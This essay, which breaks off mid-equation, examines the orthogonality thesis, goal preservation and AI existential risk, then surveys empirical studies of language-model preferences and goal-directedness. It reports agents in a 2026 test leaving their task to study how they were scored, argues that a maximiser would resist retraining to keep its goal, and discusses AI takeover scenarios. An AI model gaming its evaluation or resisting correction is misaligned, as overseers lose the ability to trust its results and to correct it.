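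Müller and Cannon instead say that Bostrom's thesis denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. That claim would be very hard to believe, because a machine that was better than people at every kind of reasoning would presumably be able to reason about goals. But the thesis is about which goals an agent can have, so it allows every highly intelligent agent to be able to reflect on its goals. The disagreement is then about whether agents would use this ability, and whether using it would change their goals.

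Häggström also denies that people's willingness to change their goals shows greater intelligence. He thinks it may come from confusion, because people don't clearly understand what they ultimately want. They try out one aim after another until something feels right, and other people can easily influence them. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, knows exactly what it wants. He compares its dedication to that of a heroin addict who steals his mother's welfare money to buy the next dose.

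Confusion probably does explain many changes of mind. But the addict is an awkward example, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and so have conflicting goals rather than a single clear one. Häggström also says it is debatable whether people have final goals at all. If they don't, people who keep revising their aims are not confused about what their final goals are.

### Can an agent be broad without being able to reflect?

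Readers of Müller and Cannon's paper have offered a mathematical counterexample, AIXI-tl, which is Hutter's limited version of the ideal reward maximiser AIXI. It considers only programs up to a length *l* and runs each for at most a time *t* before it acts. The computation required is finite but still impractical, since even a 100-bit limit allows more than 10³⁰ programs. With high enough limits, though, it would outperform people at an enormous range of tasks and go on maximising the same reward forever.

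Müller and Cannon hold that AIXI-tl, like AIXI, cannot reflect on its goal and so is not an example of an agent that reflects on its goal and decides to keep it.

This is a fair answer to anyone who uses AIXI-tl to defend the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence, but it undermines Müller and Cannon's objection to the instrumental version of the argument. They doubt that any notion of intelligence is both general enough to pose an existential risk and instrumental enough to exclude ethical reflection on goals. AIXI-tl seems to be both. With enough computing power and a connection to the outside world, it could learn to predict people, machines and markets and use them to increase its reward. By their own account, it would never question that reward.

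In his defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong distinguishes theoretical agents such as AIXI from physically possible agents, and argues separately that each type can have almost any goal. The distinction matters here because the singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, which AIXI-tl is not.

A practical machine would have to pick out what is relevant instead of trying everything. Müller and Cannon could argue that any workable way of doing this would also enable the machine to question its goals. They may be right, but this would be a prediction about engineering, and they would need evidence from how AI systems work. Showing that "intelligence" has two meanings would not establish it. They also leave some room for the opposite view by mentioning that there may be technical ways to design a system between the two extremes.

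### The argument with one meaning

The counterexample suggests how to state the argument without equivocation. Broad instrumental competence is skill at finding effective means to a given goal across a wide range of tasks and environments. It includes noticing when something outside the immediate task affects the goal. An agent that has it may or may not be able to reflect on its final goals. With this meaning throughout, the argument becomes:

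1. AI with far more broad instrumental competence than people have is a realistic prospect, and people might be unable to control it.
2. Any level of broad instrumental competence can go with more or less any final goal.
3. If people were unable to control such an AI, there would be a real chance that its pursuit of its goal would kill everyone.
4. Therefore AI with broad instrumental competence poses an existential risk to humanity.

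In Müller and Cannon's version of the argument, superintelligent AI would be out of control, but a risk requires only a chance of losing control. In discussion with readers, Müller accepted that the argument may not need the stronger claim. He also restated the problem as whether one superintelligent system could both escape human control and have any goal. The concept of broad instrumental competence is an attempt to describe such a system.

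Their version omits the third premise, which the argument needs because "can" is too weak to establish a risk. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people will build an AI they can't control. If the chance that its goal would then lead to human extinction is one in four, the overall risk is 5 per cent. If the chance is one in a million, the overall risk is one in five million. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with both figures. It removes one reason for expecting no danger, the idea that high competence would make a dangerous goal impossible, but it doesn't establish how likely such a goal is.

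Häggström also treats the conclusion as a statement about probability, and warns readers not to take "nonzero" to mean "tiny". He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 per cent. Dung is more guarded. He says the risk is significant if superintelligence is likely and giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and he calls both strong assumptions.

The argument now depends mainly on the singularity claim, the first of Müller and Cannon's two premises. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, is easy to accept in this version because broad instrumental competence is defined as skill at reaching whatever goal an agent has. Dung mentions one way the thesis could still fail in practice. Engineers can train a system to pursue almost any reward, as long as the reward isn't too rare for the system to learn from. But it is an open question whether training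 with almost any reward could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need. If only some rewards would work, the goals of very capable systems would be less varied than the thesis suggests.

Defenders of the singularity claim have to show that engineers could realistically build an AI with broad instrumental competence far above the human level, and that this competence might be enough to defeat human attempts at control. They don't have to show that the AI would surpass people at everything. Dung thinks an AI could plausibly overpower humanity if it were superior in some strategically important domains. A machine that was much better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers might be dangerous even if it was bad at moral philosophy. If so, Müller and Cannon are wrong to say that the singularity claim requires an AI with general intelligence.

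Müller has said that people who rely on instrumental intelligence should describe in more detail what such a machine would be like, based on the machines engineers are building and not only on the theory of rational choice. This is a reasonable demand, and some evidence now bears on it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents under test in July 2026 went outside their assigned task, recognised that they were doing so, and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored.

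AlphaZero cannot widen its frame, but these agents widened theirs from the task itself to the system that would judge it, apparently because that system affected whether they would pass. They also recognised a reason against what they were doing, but did it anyway. A real system can therefore widen its frame without changing its goal. The evidence about the agents' motives is limited because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that one of those analysing agents had taken part in the incident. The finding also doesn't establish that the agents were unable to ask whether a passing score was worth pursuing, since they may have had that ability and no motive to use it.

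## Would a superintelligence that can question its goals change them?

An agent that can question its final goal might never do so, or might do so and keep the goal. Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why a generally intelligent machine might go on pursuing a harmful goal:

1. It is unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It is able to reflect on them but doesn't.
3. It reflects on them but never revises them.
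4. It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.

They reject all four by pointing out that people sometimes change their goals and act on the new ones. This proves that an intelligent agent can change its goals, but not that every intelligent agent would.

Häggström rules out a superintelligence that cannot reflect on its goals, because a superintelligence by definition has every cognitive ability that people have. He also rules out a machine that revises its goals without acting on the new ones, because he takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts to achieve. On this definition, a machine that announced a new goal but carried on as before would not have changed its goal.

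Häggström is less sure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of intelligence. People seem to consider their lives as a whole more than other animals do, so a more intelligent agent might reflect on its final goal even more often. He admits that this is a wild extrapolation, and thinks the answer may depend on how engineers design the machine. But he expects that a machine that did reflect on its final goal would almost always keep it.

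### Why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal

A machine needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better. Until it changes its goal, the only standard it has is its current goal.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers devoting itself to preserving ecosystems instead. If it keeps its present goal, there is a 0.9 probability that it will build enough factories to make 10¹⁵ paperclips, ruining most of the world's ecosystems, and a 0.1 probability that people will stop it before it makes any. If it switches, it will make only the million paperclips it needs for its reports on wetlands.

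- Keep the goal: 0.9 × 10¹⁵ + 0.1 × 0 = 9 × 10¹⁴ paperclips
- Switch: 1 × 10⁶ = 10⁶ paperclips

The machine keeps its goal. It may know just as well what each choice would do to ecosystems:

| | Expected paperclips | Expected hectares of healthy ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5 billion |
| Switch to preserving ecosystems | 10⁶ | 5 billion |

A machine that already valued ecosystems would choose by the right-hand column and prefer the second row. The paperclip maximiser has the same information but chooses by the left-hand column. More intelligence would make its forecasts more accurate but would not give it a reason to choose by the right-hand column instead.

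This reasoning applies to nearly any final goal, so Omohundro and Bostrom count goal preservation among the instrumental goals that most intelligent agents would share. But it covers only changes that the agent chooses. Engineers who retrain a machine can change its goal whether or not the machine would have chosen the change. The machine would have a reason to resist retraining, but it may not be able to.

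### An offer of 10¹⁷ paperclips

Häggström describes a case in which the same calculation favours switching. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt that goal. If the captive refuses, the stronger AI will smash the captive and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The stronger AI can read the captive's source code, so the captive can't just pretend to change.

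Refusing leads to roughly zero paperclips. If the captive gives probability $q$ to the stronger AI keeping its word, obeying leads to an expected $q \times 10^{17}$, so it should obey if it trusts the promise at all. With the figures above, it should accept even without the threat if $q$ is more than 0.009, because 0.009 × 10¹⁷ equals the 9 × 10¹⁴ paperclips it could expect if left alone.

The machine's goal would really change. It would then care about wetlands and would not object if someone melted down the heap of paperclips. But it would have made the change for the sake of paperclips, so the case does not show that reflection can lead an agent to see its goal as worthless.

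Häggström adds that the result depends on how the machine makes decisions. It holds if the machine uses causal decision theory, judging an action by what it would cause, or evidential decision theory, judging an action by what one could expect on learning that the machine had chosen it. It doesn't seem to hold for functional decision theory, a newer and controversial approach designed partly to protect agents from blackmail. An agent using this approach takes into account that others can predict how it decides, and a blackmailer has little to gain from threatening an agent it knows will refuse.

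### Is changing one's goals a human weakness?

People sometimes give up a political cause to devote themselves to their families, or the reverse, and they seldom do it because someone has offered them a large amount of what they used to want. Defenders of goal preservation reply that such people never had a well-defined final goal, only a jumble of desires left by evolution and society, with different desires prevailing at different times. Häggström's explanation, that people are confused about what they want, is a version of this reply.

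Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts that human values are inconsistent but considers this useful. A hungry person eats freely and later remembers wanting to lose weight. Someone absorbed in a plan hears a twig crack, and fear takes over. Because many values compete, none leads to extremes for long, and people can respond to events they could not have planned for. If he is right, engineers might have to give a machine many competing values for it to cope with an unpredictable world, and its priorities could then shift as people's do.

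Dung also replies that perhaps people's real final goals are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, and that people don't revise these any more than a paperclip maximiser would revise its goal. This is hard to reconcile with Häggström's definition of a goal as whatever an agent acts to achieve. A hunger striker still feels the drive to eat but acts to achieve something else, if necessary until she dies. One would have to say either that her final goal is not what she acts for, or that people can set their biological drives aside.

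Dung also suggests, more plausibly, that intelligence and final goals might be closely connected in people but separate in machines, because people and machines have such different origins. If so, the fact that people change their goals would be weak evidence that machines in general would do the same, though better evidence about machines with motives like ours.

### Does rationality forbid dropping a goal?

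The goal-preservation argument assumes that an agent would be making a mistake if it gave up its goal for no gain. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the ends it has, and an agent that gives up an end no longer has it, so giving it up doesn't violate this requirement.

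Suppose Maria wants to run a marathon and knows that she has to train every day. If she keeps the goal but stays on the sofa, she is irrational. Now suppose instead that she trains through Tuesday, loses interest in the marathon on Wednesday morning and never trains again. She did what her goal required for as long as she had it, and since Wednesday she has had no goal that requires training. The timing problem is that her change of mind made her much less likely to run a marathon, yet she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time.

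The argument is convincing about Maria, who lost interest in her goal, but less convincing about an agent that decides in advance to change its goal. Suppose that on Tuesday, when Maria cares only about the marathon, someone offers her a pill that would remove her wish to run. She has a 0.8 probability of finishing the race if she refuses the pill and no chance if she takes it. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses by the goals it has at the time. Maria still wants to finish the race when she is offered the pill, so by this standard she should refuse it.

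One could answer that Maria must take the means to her goal only while she has it, and that the pill ends both the goal and the requirement. The disagreement is then about what instrumental rationality is. It permits the pill if it only forbids neglecting one's current ends, but not if it requires maximising expected utility.

Whether a goal change is rational matters less for predicting what a machine will do than how the machine works. If engineers built one to choose whatever action led to the most expected paperclips over all future time, it would refuse the pill, even if philosophers agreed that taking it would be rational. A machine built to maximise only today's output would have no reason to prevent a change of goal tonight. The timing problem is a good objection to the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, but it gives no reason to expect a long-term maximiser to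 abandon its goals.

People also have moral reasons to refuse some changes. Someone who believes that murder is wrong has a good reason not to take a pill that would make her a murderer. Southan and colleagues point out that defenders of goal preservation can't appeal to reasons like this, because their argument should hold even if there are no objective moral truths.

### Can learning about the world change a goal?

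In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) thinks that the goal-preservation argument wrongly separates what an agent believes from what it ultimately wants. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can carry out its task without human guidance, but philosophers, following Kant, usually mean that an agent decides its own goals. Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world, including itself, could become autonomous in Kant's sense, because learning could change both how it understands its goal and whether it considers the goal valid.

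He illustrates the change of meaning with a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen: if a machine has used up all the paper, and all the people who might have clipped it, are the objects it keeps making still paperclips? They have the right shape, but nobody could ever use them as paperclips. A machine that decided they were not paperclips would have a reason to stop well before it used up the universe.

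A goal can also rest on a mistaken theory. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If one of them had built a machine to remove as much phlogiston from the air as possible, the machine might have learned modern chemistry and concluded that its goal was impossible. Or it might have asked what its maker would have wanted if he had known better, and started producing oxygen. Lawyers face a similar choice when they interpret an old constitution.

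Petersen suggests that a technical specification of the alloy, shape and size might avoid the problem. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on theories too. The metre, for example, is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so its definition depends on what light, a vacuum and a second are.

He is right that new theories could change any definition, but some goals are much less exposed to this than others. When scientists adopted this definition of the metre in 1983, a sawmill that cut one-metre planks could go on cutting the same planks. "Serve humanity" is far more open to interpretation. Bostrom accepts that a machine's view of the world might change so much that it found its old values rested on confusions. Reinterpretation therefore makes it harder to predict what a machine with a given goal will do. It does less to protect people from a dangerous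 goal, since a machine could decide that useless paperclips don't count and still take all the steel people need.

It is also debatable whether reinterpreting a goal amounts to choosing a new one. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's paper, distinguishes a fixed quantity that a system measures from goals in a more abstract sense. For example, a hotel robot that always maximises its guests' ratings might aim at speed one year and friendliness the next. Its goals in the abstract sense would have changed, even though it would still be maximising the same quantity.

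Totschnig considers his argument about validity incontrovertible. He says that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value or principle supports it, and that a goal without such support is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only goals that its own values justified. He believes that this would lead the machine to change its goal on any of the main theories of where values come from: the objective world, reason, evolution or an agent's own will.

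This argument is weaker than he thinks. By definition, an agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, so it doesn't need a higher value to motivate it. An agent can also understand that a goal lacks a justification and still keep it. A father may learn that he loves his children because natural selection favoured parents who did, and that no impartial principle makes them more important than other children. He will probably still love them just as much. And if values come from an agent's own will, as one of Totschnig's theories holds, then a machine that wills paperclips has as much justification for its goal as any agent could have.

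Armstrong argues that anyone who denies that a highly intelligent agent could have a certain final goal must also accept that no training or evolution could ever produce such an agent. Even a human society that spent a million years trying to build one, with enormous resources and every motive to succeed, would have to fail. Totschnig could accept this, because he thinks that any such machine would drop the goal once it understood what goals were. But he would need to show that it is impossible to build a machine that understands justification and is indifferent to it, and his general account of what goals are does not show this.

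### Do intelligence and good values develop together?

Even if an intelligent machine could have terrible goals, the normal ways of making a machine intelligent might also give it decent ones. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested something like this in 2020, in a passage that Dung quotes. He argued that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important features of a situation, such as someone's pain, may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths, who lack normal moral responses, also have certain cognitive deficits. If the connection is deep enough, moral responsiveness in a highly intelligent machine would be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence".

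Dung's distinction between understanding morality and being motivated by it is a good reply to Railton's hypothesis if "responding" to pain means recognising that it matters morally. The reply fails if "responding" also includes being moved to help, because the hypothesis is then about motives as well as abilities. Railton's hypothesis is best read as a prediction about learning. The evidence from psychopaths gives it only modest support, because a single cause might damage both moral feeling and some kinds of thinking in human brains, and machines might not share that cause. Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so the orthogonality thesis could be true even if his prediction is correct.

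Heylighen argues for a closer connection between intelligence and values. He defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that natural selection would otherwise have eliminated by killing the animal. Values also act as filters for relevance, since an animal's senses pick out what matters to its survival and ignore most of the rest. Heylighen thinks that an intelligence without values would face the frame problem in its worst form, because it would have no way to narrow down a vast number of possibilities. A game of chess with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways. An answer of 500 words, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms.

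No machine could check all of these. According to Heylighen, large language models don't have to, because they have learned from human writing which continuations are plausible. He thinks they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge, so he concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible would propose human flesh as a raw material.

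Heylighen's numbers prove that exhaustive search is impossible, but not that an intelligent agent needs humane values. Chess programs face the same 4 × 10⁸⁸ possibilities and play far better than people, with winning as their only goal. They need to judge well which moves are promising, and that judgement serves the goal. He might answer that chess is a closed world and that no such method works in the open one. Even so, an agent would need a sense of what was relevant to its goal, and it could have that sense while pursuing a terrible goal, as a skilled burglar does.

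Heylighen's account of language models is also too optimistic. He writes that the texts they learn from are highly unlikely to include criminal plans, but history books, court reports and crime novels contain many. A model that has learned to continue such texts can describe how people plan murders as well as how they condemn them. He recognises part of this problem, since he wants guardrails to stop models from helping with bombs and blackmail. The OpenAI agents that studied how their test was scored knew that they were going beyond their task, so the values they had absorbed did not stop them.

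His argument makes it less likely that a mind built around a single explicit number would become flexible enough to outwit everyone. If people reach superintelligence by training on human writing, its first goals may be many, vague and largely human. That would undermine the paperclip story's starting assumption that the machine has a single goal. We still wouldn't know whether the machine would keep its first goals, and experiments on present models are a better guide to that than evolutionary history.

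### Why moral truth might not be enough

If murder is objectively wrong, a superintelligence might discover this and give up any goal that required murder. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats this as one of several serious but inconclusive objections to the standard theory of AI goals. In his reply to Müller and Cannon, he separates three conditions that would all have to hold:

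- **Moral realism:** there are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks.
- **Knowability:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- **Moral internalism:** an agent that knows what is right is thereby motivated to do it.

Suppose a machine plans to flood an inhabited valley to generate electricity. If moral realism is false, it can find out that people object, but there is no objective fact that they are right. If the flood is objectively wrong, the machine may still go ahead, either because it has no way to find this out or because the knowledge doesn't motivate it to stop.

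Even some motivation would not be enough, because people often feel motivated to keep a promise and still break it. The argument therefore requires an especially strong form of internalism, in which moral knowledge compels a sufficiently intelligent agent to act. Häggström calls the whole combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

Dung uses the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to report what specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, said about two of the conditions.

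| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

The survey didn't ask whether moral truths are knowable, but Dung says that few people in current debates deny that they are. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 per cent of the specialists would favour both (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower, because moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. These figures measure only how popular the views are.

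Dung's main argument is that even if the strong view is true, it would not make a superintelligence behave well. Philosophers have long argued about amoralists, people who understand morality very well but don't care about it. An amoralist could be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but never feels moved to follow it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that when she calls an action wrong, she is not sincerely making a moral judgement. Perhaps she only means that other people call it wrong.

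Internalism, on this reading, is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Similarly, if we counted a promise as sincere only when the speaker intends to keep it, then by definition everyone who made a sincere promise would intend to keep it, but swindlers would still make insincere promises. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, a strong internalist could conclude that it had never really judged killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, is not comforting.

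An internalist might answer that a superintelligence surpasses people in every domain, so it must be able to make real moral judgements and not just imitate them. But if a real moral judgement requires the right motivation, an agent can fail to make one without reasoning any worse. Not every sufficiently intelligent agent could then come to know moral truths in this demanding sense, so the condition of knowability would fail. A defender of the argument would have to show that intelligence itself produces moral motivation, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

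Häggström recommends treating the matter as uncertain. Suppose the existential risk from superintelligence is 20 per cent if any of the three conditions fails, and there is a one in four chance that all three hold and make the machine safe. The overall risk is then 0.75 × 20, or 15 per cent. The possibility of moral truth lowers the risk in this example, but nobody could responsibly rely on it alone.

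### Where revised goals might settle

Changes in a machine's goals might also limit which goals it can settle on without leading it to moral truth. Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures all possible goals as points in a space, and a machine that revises its goal as moving through that space. A goal is an end point if a machine that reached it would keep it.

If the orthogonality thesis is right, nearly every goal is a possible end point. If the three moral conditions hold, there may be only one, the goal that morality prescribes. Conceivably, there are none, and a machine would keep revising its goals forever. In Häggström's middle case, there are several end points, and the machine's final goal depends on its initial one.

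A marble released on hilly ground behaves similarly. It can't come to rest on a slope, but it may settle in any of several valleys, and whoever releases it can choose the valley without placing it exactly at the bottom. Likewise, engineers would not have to specify a perfect goal, but they would need to know which end points were good for people and which starting goals led to them. They would have less freedom than under the orthogonality thesis. A small error in the starting goal might correct itself, but if that goal were near the dividing line between two end points, like a marble near the top of a ridge, the error could send the machine to the wrong one.

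Nobody has mapped these valleys, and nothing guarantees that any of them would be good for people. Totschnig similarly concludes that the fear of a paperclip maximiser and the hope of a superintelligence under human control are both unfounded, because a machine that chooses its own goals could reject "serve humanity" as easily as "make paperclips".

Even a machine that became perfectly moral might not preserve humanity. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best. They don't advocate it, and they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They think it would be odd to speak of a "risk" if a superintelligence reached this conclusion. Most people would still want to know about the possibility in advance.

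Bostrom considers what a machine might do if hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, were objectively true. A machine that acted on this truth would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are surely not that arrangement, so the machine would have reason to convert them too. For the case in which people could still choose the machine's values, Bostrom proposes a compromise that sets aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and leaves a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium. A machine that had to follow hedonistic utilitarianism strictly could not accept this, because a galaxy of people would contain less pleasure than a galaxy of hedonium.

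## Do more capable AI systems have better or more stable goals?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but researchers can study how the apparent goals of existing models vary with ability. The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, so this evidence can't refute it, but it can suggest which combinations are likely.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) distinguishes the orthogonality thesis from the claim that it is hard to give an AI the values one wants, or at least to be confident before releasing it that one has succeeded. Experiments on models are relevant mainly to the second claim.

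Trends are hard to interpret because developers train abilities and values together. Suppose a company's large model gives fewer harmful answers than its small one. Greater ability may have improved the large model's values, or the company may have worked harder at making it harmless. Comparing the released models can't separate these explanations. To find out, researchers could give models of different sizes the same training in values, or change one model's values and check whether its abilities change too.

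### Do preferences become more coherent as models improve?

In these studies, a model's "preferences" are patterns in its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They drew the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes and asked about each pair in both orders.

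They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently at different times, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

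Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent.

Models with more coherent preferences did not clearly have better ones. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, but GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. The preferences of more capable models were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this similarity comes from overlapping training data, so it is weak evidence that intelligence itself leads to particular values.

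A ranking can also be coherent without being a set of goals. A shop's price list, for example, ranks thousands of goods without any cycles. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers a river clean enough to swim in over a new concert hall, it should also prefer a river clean enough to drink from over the concert hall.

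Ajayi and colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a ladder if improving the statement never made the model less likely to choose it. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

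The test is strict because a single dip means the model fails the whole ladder. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, a model would pass only about 61 per cent of the time. The test is lenient in another respect, because a model passes if its choices don't respond to the improvements at all. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but also the smallest share of comparisons with a reliable upward trend, 58 per cent.

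The pass rate did not rise steadily with size. GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes, which Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning before each answer:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models but lowered the pass rate of another, GLM-4.5. Comparing models by size is also difficult because developers often train small models on the output of large ones. The results cast doubt on a simple link between scale and coherence, and they don't show whether the preferences were good.

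### Do stated preferences guide behaviour?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking.

Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. Zhou and Ackerman varied whether the model had ranked that outcome near the top or the bottom, and also tried other changes to the prompt for comparison. Three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the promises.

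| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of an outcome the model ranked high | Promise of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea for strong effort | The same prompt without the plea | 76.8% |
| Telling the model it is "world-class" | Telling it that it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promise of a harmful outcome | No promised outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models an outcome they preferred didn't reliably change the quality of their work. They could have done better, because they did when the prompt asked for more effort. Promised outcomes did have some effect, since harmful ones made their work worse, perhaps because developers had trained them to avoid helping with harm. A model might still treat an imaginary sponsor's promise as unimportant and respond differently to real consequences.

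Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But these answers are still stated choices. If a system's goals are what motivates its behaviour, as Dung suggests, a ranking that doesn't affect a model's work isn't good evidence of its goals. Trends in such rankings therefore can't show whether goals and ability are independent.

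### Knowing what is right and acting on it

As a model becomes more capable, it might understand morality better without behaving any better, and some safety tests don't distinguish better understanding from better behavior. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined were strongly correlated with general capability. Scores for truthfulness and alignment rose with capability, while scores for bias and calibrated confidence were much less correlated with it. A more capable model may score higher on a truthfulness test because it can answer more questions correctly, even if it is no less likely to deceive.

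In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared what models say they value with the actions they choose. Ten models filled in a standard questionnaire about ten values, including security, tradition and benevolence. They also chose between actions in 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit, with each action representing a different value. For comparison, 47 people filled in the questionnaire and responded to a sample of the situations.

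The correlation between stated values and chosen actions averaged only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each correlation compares ten values, so the difference between the two averages means little. A low correlation need not be hypocrisy, since someone who values adventure may sensibly advise a stranger with large debts to keep a secure job.

In a separate experiment, four models identified the action that matched a given value 88.7 per cent of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who held that value; one model's accuracy fell by up to 6.6 percentage points for a single value.

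How closely a model's stated values appear to match its choices also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that the match was much better when models could give neutral answers to abstract questions about their values. But when models could also answer "depends" in concrete situations, many did so consistently, and the correlation between stated values and choices fell to near zero or below.

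Even the concrete choices in these experiments were between written options. A stricter test would compare a model's score on moral reasoning with its behavior in a task where, for example, it could deceive a customer to meet a sales target. If more capable models scored higher on moral reasoning but deceived just as often, that would support Dung's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation. Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with this distinction but can't establish it.

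### Do models use all of their ability?

Arguments about superintelligence usually assume that an agent applies all its skill to its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far this was true of eight models available in spring 2025. Their score compares a model's result with the best result its abilities would allow:

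$$GD=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow}-\text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks 5 to 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were inaccurate, so a careful model would take several and average them. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well each model could estimate a block's height, and from this calculated how tall a tower it should have been able to build.

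Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average. A model that could build an 18 cm tower but builds a 17 cm one has a goal-directedness of (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A weaker model that also builds a 17 cm tower scores 1, because that is the tallest it could build.

No model was fully goal-directed in every task. Some models took many measurements when the whole task was to estimate a height, but fewer when the estimate was only the first step in building a tower. GPT-4o was excellent at carrying out a building plan it was given, but no better than other models when it also had to devise the plan. Encouragement in the prompt helped only partly. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

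The evidence comes from one simple environment and from models that are now old. A model might also have taken few measurements because its developers had trained it to be brief, in which case it was balancing the given goal against another one. Still, the study gives some reason to treat ability and effort as separate. It doesn't show whether ability is separate from the content of final goals, since the experimenters supplied every goal.

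Success at assigned tasks is poor evidence about a model's own goals for another reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with bad objectives may be helpful because that serves its objectives. Good behaviour is weaker evidence about a system's goals when the system is more capable.

### Are the errors of abler models systematic or random?

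An AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that makes unpredictable mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of models' error is of each kind. They divided error into bias, which is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next:

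$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

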